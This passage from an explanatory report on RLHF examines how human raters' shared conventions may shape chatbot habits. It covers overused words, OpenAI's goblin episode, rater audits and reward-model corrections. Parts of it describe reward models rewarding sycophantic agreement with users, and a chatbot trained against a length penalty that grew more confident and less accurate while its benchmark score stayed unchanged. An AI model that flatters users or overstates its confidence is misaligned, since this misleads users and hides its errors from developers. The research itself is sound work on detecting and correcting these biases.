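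They then checked the dialect theory against the International Corpus of English, a set of matched text collections from different countries. None of the 21 words stood out in any one variety of English, so the check did not support Hern. But it was a weak check because most of the national collections have only about a million words, so they contain very few uses of a rare word like "delve".

Another test compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The Base version had learned only to predict text, while the Chat version had also gone through fine-tuning and human feedback. Juzek and Ward measured how well each version predicted the human and the ChatGPT-written abstracts (lower figures mean better prediction):

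| Abstracts written by | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's prose was slightly harder to predict than human prose for Llama Base but clearly easier for Llama Chat, so something in the later training brought Llama closer to ChatGPT's style. The test can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of the later training, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other features of ChatGPT's writing.

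Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one without. When the abstract with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose it about eight percentage points less often than chance would predict. They showed no clear preference in the other pairs. Participants may have read that "delve" was a mark of AI writing, in which case their choices don't show how raters reacted to the word before it had that reputation. Requiring ChatGPT to use particular words may also have made those abstracts worse.

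### An experiment with people like raters

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), their second study, fixed several of these problems. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to two versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct, and had each write the rest. Instruct had been trained on human preferences, among other things. It used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base, it used 813 significantly more often than the human authors did.

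Next they gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase from Base to Instruct, divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" had risen by about 8,343%, so each use added 8.3 points to an abstract's total. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out any that were too long or too short, along with any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study, because "delve" had become notorious. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

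Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to stand in for raters. All came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the pairs and said which version they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward dropped 187 people, most for failing hidden attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants picked the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

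That is a small preference, and the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The main statistical test gave a probability below 0.01 that chance alone would produce such a result, but it treated all 4,039 choices as independent, when about 213 people made them, judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It again put the share at 52.4%, but they tested whether the share differed from zero instead of from 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

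Participants chose the high-scoring version 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced" and only 46.6% of the time when it did. "Nuanced" had increased more than any other word between Base and Instruct. If the model had learned the word simply because raters liked it, participants should have chosen the high-scoring version more often when it contained the word. People may have come to associate "nuanced" with AI, as they had with "delve". Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and they say it needs confirming.

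Policy training could amplify even a slight preference of 52.4%. But with β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the favoured wording by only about 2.6, which wouldn't explain why "nuanced" became 84 times as common.

The experiment can't show that a pool of raters formed a convention, because participants worked alone. Their only instruction was to say which abstract they preferred, and they had no calibration sessions or team lead to correct them. They already had whatever taste they showed when they arrived. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as American office workers or British retirees, so the taste may not be particular to the people Juzek and Ward recruited.

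Juzek and Ward leave the cause open. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the chatbot might have picked up a change in how younger people use language. Raters' region or dialect might matter instead. Or people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, wherever the words come from. This last explanation is closest to the matching game, because "intricate" is as easy to spot as a closing caveat, and a whole pool of raters could come to rely on it. The experiment offers no evidence that this happened.

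### Testing the dialect explanation

Chooi (2026) found a more direct way to test the influence of Nigerian raters in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*. Scale AI's Remotasks platform cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months earlier and released Llama 3.1 four months later. If Meta used Remotasks, Nigerians could have helped train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks Meta was very likely a client of Scale AI, but Meta has not published who its raters were.

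Chooi had both models answer standard sets of prompts, then compared how often pairs of adjacent words appeared in their answers and in samples of Nigerian and American English. Chooi measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no word pairs.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian sample | Distance from US sample | Difference |
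|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew during Llama 2's later training and shrank during Llama 3.1's, as one would expect if Nigerian raters had influenced only Llama 2. Chooi also found that Llama 2 Chat tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 Instruct wrote "it's", and pointed out that formal Nigerian English avoids contractions.

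But these shifts are tiny. Llama 2 Chat ended up slightly farther from the Nigerian sample than its base model was, and it looks more Nigerian only because it moved even farther from the American sample. Both base models were also closer to the Nigerian sample than to the American one before any rater had influenced them, most likely because the two samples contain different kinds of writing, a limitation that Chooi acknowledges. Meta may also have changed other parts of its training between the two releases.

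The counts for "delve" are too small to support a conclusion. Word pairs containing it were about four times as frequent in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but the Nigerian sample had only five such pairs, from roughly three uses of the word. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which probably had no Nigerian raters, produced 12 such pairs, compared with seven from Llama 2 Chat.

Evidence from other languages also counts against a purely dialectal explanation. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the original human-written ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages. The popularity of one English word in Lagos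 can't easily explain why a chatbot overuses its counterparts in other languages. Raters of English answers might instead have rewarded statements about what is important, whatever the wording, and the model could have carried that habit into other languages.

Dashes are another habit popularly attributed to raters' dialect. In the blog post *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke, a software engineer, does a quick check that counts against this theory. Dashes made up 0.022% of words in a collection of Nigerian English, compared with 0.25% or more in a study of English in general. The two figures come from different kinds of text, but it is hard to attribute a tenfold gap to that when it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Goedecke suspects that AI companies began training on scanned books from around 1900, which use more dashes, though he calls this largely speculation.

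### Measuring the shift automatically

The words that models overuse change from one model to the next. In Juzek and Ward's first study, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in GPT-4o-mini's, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Researchers' hand-compiled lists of suspicious words will therefore soon be out of date.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, replaced the hand-made list with two formulas. They split 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT in half and had the base and instruct versions of six models write the second halves. From each text they took a stretch of 50 words and recorded which words appeared in it at least once, so that one text repeating a term ten times would count only once. Let H, B and I be the shares of human, base and instruct texts in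 which a word appears. The Lexical Alignment Score measures how much the instruct model overuses it:

overuse = I − H

The Triangulated Preference Shift estimates how much of this arose after the base model:

shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human texts, 3% of base texts and 8% of instruct texts. The overuse is 6 percentage points, the gap between the instruct and human texts. The shift is 4 points, because the formula takes the 5-point gap between the instruct and base texts and subtracts the 1-point gap between the base and human texts.

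On average, the six models overused "furthermore" by 7.7 points, and 7.5 of those points arose after the base stage. They overused "suggest" even more, by 9.3 points, but the base models already overused it by 9.6, so that habit probably came from pretraining rather than raters.

Juzek and colleagues found that the instruct versions of five of the six models were closer to human usage overall than their base versions. When they counted only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), four of the six instruct versions were farther from human usage than their base versions. Later training seems to make a model's prose more human in most respects while exaggerating its use of certain content words.

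The "preference shift" formula doesn't separate the effects of learning from preferences and learning from sample answers, and instruct models have usually done both. It also includes no data about raters, so it can't be used to tell whether they liked a word, or why. Juzek and colleagues suggest checking the formula against OLMo's published training data. They also raise the possibility that training is working as intended, and that chatbots reproduce the tastes of data workers whose expectations differ from users'. This would be difficult to check for current chatbots, because Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models as of October 2026.

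### OpenAI's goblins

Usually only a model's developer can inspect its training process. OpenAI published the results of one such inspection in April 2026. *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures rose again.

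OpenAI then found that the habit was concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. So OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

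That figure is the share of datasets in which answers mentioning the creatures scored higher, not how much higher they scored. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness rather than the word may have raised their scores. Swapping "goblin" for "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both would show whether the word itself makes a difference. The effect on the chatbot would be much the same either way, because training makes a word more common if it regularly appears in high-scoring answers.

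OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the model also began mentioning the creatures more often without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. For instance, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might also double from 0.02% to 0.04% of other answers. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop strengthened the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so answers with goblins taught the model to produce more of them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after the setting was retired.

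OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so for Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's "The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us", the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

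OpenAI does not say where the Nerdy reward came from. It might have been a reward model trained on people's choices, or an AI judge using a written description of the personality. If it was trained on people's choices, a few raters may have found goblins funny, or a whole team may have come to treat whimsical creatures as the mark of a nerdy answer. Only the team's shared standard would be a convention, and OpenAI's account gives no reason to think it more likely than the other explanations.

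### The two cases along the causal chain

The evidence on overused words and the evidence on goblins cover different parts of the path from raters to chatbot:

| Step | Overused words | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Raters develop a convention | No evidence; the participants had never worked together | No evidence |
| Their choices reflect it | Stand-ins for raters chose the wordier text 52.4% of the time | OpenAI doesn't say whether people's choices shaped the reward |
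| A reward model learns it | Not tested | The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets, but it may not have learned this from raters |
| Further training carries it into the chatbot | Instruct versions use the words far more than base versions, but they differ in several kinds of training | Mentions rose during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions |

The two cases can't be combined into a single account of how raters' preferences reach a chatbot, because they concern different models, different words and possibly different kinds of reward. Llama 3's developers also tuned it directly on preference pairs, so there was no separate reward model to inspect at that stage. The slight preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment might have faded in training, and OpenAI's reward might have been higher for mentions of goblins even if no rater preferred them.

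The goblin case also shows why it can be hard to tell from a chatbot's answers which raters a habit came from. If a chatbot starts ending its recipes with advice to consult a professional, the people who rated recipes may never have rewarded that advice. It could have come from raters of medical answers, who had good reason to want it, and spread to recipes during training.

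## Tests of ways to detect and correct conventions

It is hard to tell whether raters caused a habit once it appears in a chatbot's answers, so a company has a better chance of finding a convention earlier, in the labels. But most routine checks look for careless raters, and raters who follow a convention may be the most consistent in the pool.

### Why asking twice isn't enough

A simple way to test a label is to show the rater the same item again later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend this check in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. Survey researchers have long used it to find people who answer questions without having an opinion. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times on a scale of 1 to 100, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

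Another test changes only the wording of a request. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, raters saw three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

A convention would pass both tests. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater would give the same verdict next month, because the preference is real, "just about a different construct than intended".

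Removing inconsistent raters could strengthen a convention. In the matching game, if raters' errors are random, those who look for a caveat will give a repeated item the same label 95% of the time, and those who read for meaning only 70%. Suppose 10 of a pool's 40 raters look for the caveat, and the company drops everyone who repeats fewer than 80% of their labels. With enough repeated items, the company would drop nearly all 30 raters who read for meaning, and those who follow the convention would go from a quarter of the pool to almost all of it. Real raters who read for meaning may well misread an answer the same way twice, which would narrow the gap in consistency.

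Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out less consistent raters can shift the standard for what counts as harmful, as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The researchers simulated panels of five raters that decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. Removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts according to the main text, but on 17 prompts according to an appendix. Keeping only the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 11 prompts.

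The study didn't test whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better. Its measure of consistency is also debatable, because it compares a rater's scores for different requests on the same theme, such as privacy. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme could look inconsistent.

### Comparing a pool with outsiders, answer by answer

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning to detect differences in interpretation, though they didn't apply it in their experiments. Exam boards use it to find unfair questions. They compare candidates from two groups who have the same total score, and if one group still does worse on a question, that question may depend on something besides the skill the exam is meant to measure.

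With raters, the total becomes leniency, or how many answers a person passes overall. A basic version of the model is:

log-odds of passing an answer = rater's leniency + answer's general appeal + pool effect for that answer

The pool effect is the difference in ratings between insiders and outsiders who are equally lenient. If it is near zero for every answer, the two groups apply the same standard.

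A hypothetical set of 120 answers has 60 complete and 60 incomplete ones. Caveats appear in 40 of the complete answers and 20 of the incomplete ones. A typical rater who looks for caveats and a typical rater who reads for completeness will each pass 60 answers, so neither looks strict or lenient. But the rater who reads for completeness passes about 16 of the 20 complete answers without a caveat and about four of the 20 incomplete answers with one. The rater who looks for caveats passes almost none of the first group and nearly all of the second. These 40 answers have large pool effects, and someone who reads through them has a good chance of noticing what they have in common.

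The comparison requires raters from outside the group, and a second team with the same trainer would not qualify. It also assumes that most answers are unaffected by either group's conventions, because a convention that affected nearly every answer would distort the totals used to match the raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items costs about 5% of the labelling budget. Their most thorough set of checks, which includes differential item functioning and interviews with 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria, roughly doubles the cost.

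### A worked audit

Suppose a company suspects that its pool has an unusual standard for "complete" but doesn't know what it is. It picks 400 answers and collects two labels for each from the pool and two from outsiders, who have only the written guidelines. Inter-rater reliability is 0.60 in the pool and 0.50 among the outsiders, and cross-kappa between the two groups is 0.20. The normalised value is:

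0.20 / √(0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 0.37

Given the raters' reliability, cross-kappa would be about 0.55 if the groups shared a standard, but it is 0.20. Both groups pass half of the answers, so a pool rater and an outsider agree on 60% of answers instead of about 77%.

The company should first check how much the result depends on which answers it picked. It can draw 400 answers at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, recalculate the normalised value, and do this a thousand times. If nearly all the values fall between, say, 0.25 and 0.50, chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

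Next, it should look for the source of the disagreement by sorting the answers according to visible features such as length, lists and closing caveats. In this example, caveats stand out:

| Answers | Passed by the pool | Passed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| With a closing caveat | 87% | 53% |
| Without a closing caveat | 13% | 47% |

The pool could still be responding to something that tends to accompany the caveat, such as a cautious tone throughout the answer. To check, the company can take 50 answers, make two versions of each that differ only in the caveat, and have different raters judge the two versions. If adding the caveat raises the pool's pass rate but not the outsiders', the pool is responding to the caveat itself.

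That does not show whether people learned the rule at work. To test this, the company can have new recruits label some of the answers before their first calibration session and a different set of answers two months later. If their labels resemble the outsiders' at first and the pool's later, the rule meets the definition of an in-group convention. If they already favour caveats in the first round, recruitment is the more likely cause.

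### Finding the rule in the data

An auditor can sort answers by caveat only if someone has thought of caveats. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find such features without guessing them in advance. It has three steps:

1. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few items on a short menu. Their menu had 32 items, called features, and a typical pair used about four.
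2. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes the contrast in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the model's verdicts match its actual values better than chance would explain.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

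Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so they left out a good deal but captured most of what was predictable. These are some of the effects:

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
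| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and the Reddit data come from users' votes on comments. Flippant jokes helped an answer on both sites but hurt it in the Anthropic data.

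These contrasts don't show that each group had its own convention, because the datasets contain different prompts and answers. For example, hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the sustainability result, since about 75% of Community Alignment's participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that the answers mentioned sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question.

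A company could use this method to search for conventions by applying it to pairs that both its own pool and a group of outsiders have judged. The first two steps don't use anyone's choices, so the features would be the same for both groups, and the company would only need to run the regression separately for each. If a closing caveat added 20 points in the pool and nothing among outsiders, it would be a strong candidate for a convention. The method would miss the caveat if both answers in every pair had one, or if caveats were too rare to be included in the list of features.

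Movva and colleagues also tested a correction by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on the corrected data picked it on 46.2%, and overall performance on the benchmark didn't drop.

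The result shows that developers can reverse a learned preference by changing fairly few well-chosen labels. But the researchers overruled LMArena's visitors, whose choices may have reflected their real preferences. A company could use the same technique to remove a rater pool's convention or to erase an opinion it dislikes, so it should have evidence from outsiders before it changes any labels.

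### Rewriting the guidelines

Changing existing labels doesn't improve the next batch. Giving raters better instructions is a more lasting correction, but Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that those running a project must first decide whether raters should give their own opinions or all apply one standard. If the instructions are descriptive, meaning that raters give their own opinions, disagreement is part of the result. If they are prescriptive, disagreement means that a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap.

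The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions. Detailed guidelines raised agreement above the level that many managed pools reach, so a project doesn't necessarily need unwritten rules to get consistent labels. But hate speech is probably easier to define than "complete" or "helpful".

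A pool with a convention fits neither approach. Its labels follow one standard, as prescriptive labels should, but nobody outside can read that standard.

Projects can use disagreements to find gaps in the guidelines before raters settle them privately. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) designed *Revolt*, a system for crowdworkers that turns disagreements into explicit categories. They point out that the usual remedies for poor labels, such as screening workers, don't help when the guidelines are ambiguous, and can lead a project to reject honest work. If raters disagree about recipes that omit cooking times, for example, a project could put those answers in a separate category and decide openly whether to call them complete. The approach depends on raters still disagreeing, so it would work best before the first calibration session.

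Sometimes raters need more information about the item rather than a longer rule. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and Card (2019) found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect. Röttger and colleagues note that such prompts reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. A chatbot project could similarly tell raters what the user was trying to do, which would give them a reason to look past the closing caveat.

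Other techniques come from law, where courts also have to apply general words to particular cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on AI judges, using rules adapted from a public set of principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The five judge models often interpreted the rules differently. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

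One technique was to tell every judge how to interpret the text, for instance narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. The benefit varied, and only a few of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement on a rule about wanting only humanity's good.

The other technique was to rewrite the rule, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. He and colleagues had one model judge each conversation under all 12 interpretive instructions and measured disagreement by entropy:

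entropy = −Σ (share giving each verdict) × log₂(share giving that verdict)

Entropy is 1 when the verdicts are evenly split and 0 when they are unanimous. One dissenting verdict out of 12 gives about 0.41, which was roughly the average for the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity". A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered the entropy. The best version, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", averaged 0.033 on 5,000 conversations. The other four rules they rewrote also ended up below 0.10.

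The rewriting sometimes changed what a rule required. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, but the revision required only that answers not promote or condone them. Read literally, a pancake recipe would fail the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it would pass the revised one. The revision is more sensible but also easier to satisfy. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Similarly, a company that rewrites its definition of "complete" until its raters agree could end up defining it as "ends with a caveat".

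He and colleagues didn't test human raters. They used 12 prompts to one model, which is a narrow substitute for a varied group of people. But their method could be a cheap way to find ambiguous guidelines before hiring raters.

### Changing the pool

A company might instead bring in new raters. The matching game suggests that this will fail if newcomers have to agree with the existing raters. Suppose all 40 raters use the caveat and the company replaces ten of them with careful readers. A newcomer who keeps reading for meaning will match a randomly chosen colleague about 55% of the time, compared with about 85% for one who switches to the caveat. Reading for meaning would produce as many matches as using the caveat only if the company replaced roughly 70% of the pool at once.

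Smaller rotations could work if the company temporarily stopped scoring newcomers against their colleagues. New recruits also provide outsiders' judgements at no extra cost, if someone saves their first labels before correcting them. Moving people between teams in the same pool is less promising because it can spread one team's convention to the others.

Outside adjudicators can help, but projects usually send them only disputes, and raters who share a convention rarely disagree. Two raters who both look for caveats agree on 95% of answers, so the adjudicator would see only the other 5%, mostly cases where one rater overlooked a caveat. The company should also send adjudicators a random sample of the labels on which raters agree.

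Suppose an outside adjudicator reads for meaning and is right 82% of the time. If two raters judge completeness only by checking for a caveat, and caveats are unrelated to completeness, the adjudicator will reject about 50 of every 100 labels on which they agree. If the two raters read carefully instead, the adjudicator will reject about 21. A difference that large would show up in a small sample. Adjudicators must also stay out of calibration sessions, or they will gradually adopt the group's conventions.

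Keeping each rater's labels separate costs little and makes these comparisons possible. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, which discards the record of who disagreed and when. Movva and colleagues used the individual records in Community Alignment to estimate how strongly each person responded to a feature:

probability of choosing an answer = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and βₐ is the effect of the feature on rater a. The function σ converts the total into a probability. Raters differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

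A company could estimate the same quantity for closing caveats and plot it against the time each rater has spent in the pool. If βₐ is near zero for new raters and rises over their first two months, they are probably learning a rule on the job. If it jumps for everyone in the same week, the company should check whether the team lead gave a new instruction. Once everybody follows the convention, however, the individual estimates will be nearly identical, and the company will again need outsiders for comparison.

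### Correcting the reward model

A developer may have only a finished reward model and no access to the people who rated its training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct such models from the inside with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. A reward model turns each answer into an internal list of numbers, h, just before it calculates the score. The researchers collect pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as hedging, and average the difference between their internal lists. This gives a direction, p, associated with the feature. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

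corrected h = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and α sets how much of it to remove (1 means all of it). The model calculates the score from the corrected list, so it doesn't need retraining.

In a hedging test similar to the caveat example, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five reward models preferred direct answers to hedged ones even when both were wrong, and hedging a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction made the penalty smaller. The models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could get right, but they now tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

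The method also reduced length biases, which differed between reward models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the opposite bias. When Fein and colleagues used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematical problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Correction didn't work for agreement with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models agreed between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Weakening this tendency also made them less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. A convention about caveats could cause the same problem. In medical answers, advice to see a doctor may be a mark of quality, and removing everything associated with it could reduce the model's ability to recognise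 a safe answer.

Even a correction that works on the reward model may have side effects in the chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for longer answers. Under the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 204 without it. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed these side effects.

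Without the penalty, training did not change confidence or factual accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues think the training shifted from one flawed feature to another. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so discouraging length also discourages doubt, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

They also proved that developers can't rule out such a shift by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. They constructed four cases with the same corrected reward model and test data, but different starting chatbots. In one case, the correction succeeds. In another, it improves the answers but increases some other flawed feature. In the other two, it makes the answers worse, either by shifting the problem or by removing something useful. Every score from the fixed test set is identical in all four cases, even if the test includes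 perfect knowledge of each answer's quality.

Developers can distinguish these outcomes by examining the answers the chatbot gives after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model with at least two starting chatbots and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough to show that a correction had fully succeeded. They also retested the method from *One Bias After Another*, and answers improved with four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the retest isn't independent.

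A company that stops rewarding a chatbot for closing caveats should therefore check more than the last sentence of each answer. The chatbot might move its warnings to the opening sentence, or stop expressing doubt even when doubt is warranted. Similarly, if new guidelines forbid raters to reward caveats but their bonuses still depend on agreement, they may settle on rewarding closing summaries instead. Nobody seems to have tested this in a pool of raters, but the matching game gives them the same incentive to use the next easy cue.

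### Conventions worth keeping

A company may not want to remove every convention. "Complete" is too vague to apply consistently without some shared interpretation, and no guidelines can settle every case in advance. As He and colleagues point out, lawmakers sometimes choose broad wording on purpose because they can't foresee future circumstances. Courts then fill in the meaning case by case, and later courts follow their rulings. Raters who develop a common reading of "complete" could be doing equally useful work.

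Röttger and colleagues also give good reasons to want a single standard. A social media company has to apply one policy to hateful posts even though its users disagree about what is hateful. The written policy can be very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Raters need training and time to use a document like that, and it will still have gaps.

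These are good arguments for a shared interpretation, but it doesn't have to be private. Courts publish their rulings and reasons, so lawyers who weren't present can learn a rule and challenge it. Rating projects could similarly record each difficult answer, the decision and the reason for it, and test the resulting rules on new coders, as Krippendorff's conditions require. A rule that passes becomes a public definition, which users can accept or reject.

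Cost is a stronger defence of conventions. Suppose a caveat gives the right verdict on 90% of answers, much better than in the earlier examples. Both kinds of rater are as accurate in applying their methods as in the matching game, and readers' errors are independent. The share of final labels that are right depends on how many raters judge each answer and vote:

| Raters per answer | Reading for meaning | Looking for a caveat |
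|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 90% |
| 5 | 96% | 90% |

With one rater per answer, the caveat rule gives better and faster labels than careful reading, so a project with little money might reasonably keep it. Careful reading is slightly better with three raters and clearly better with five, because careful readers' errors cancel out, while raters who use the caveat rule share errors that remain when their labels are combined.
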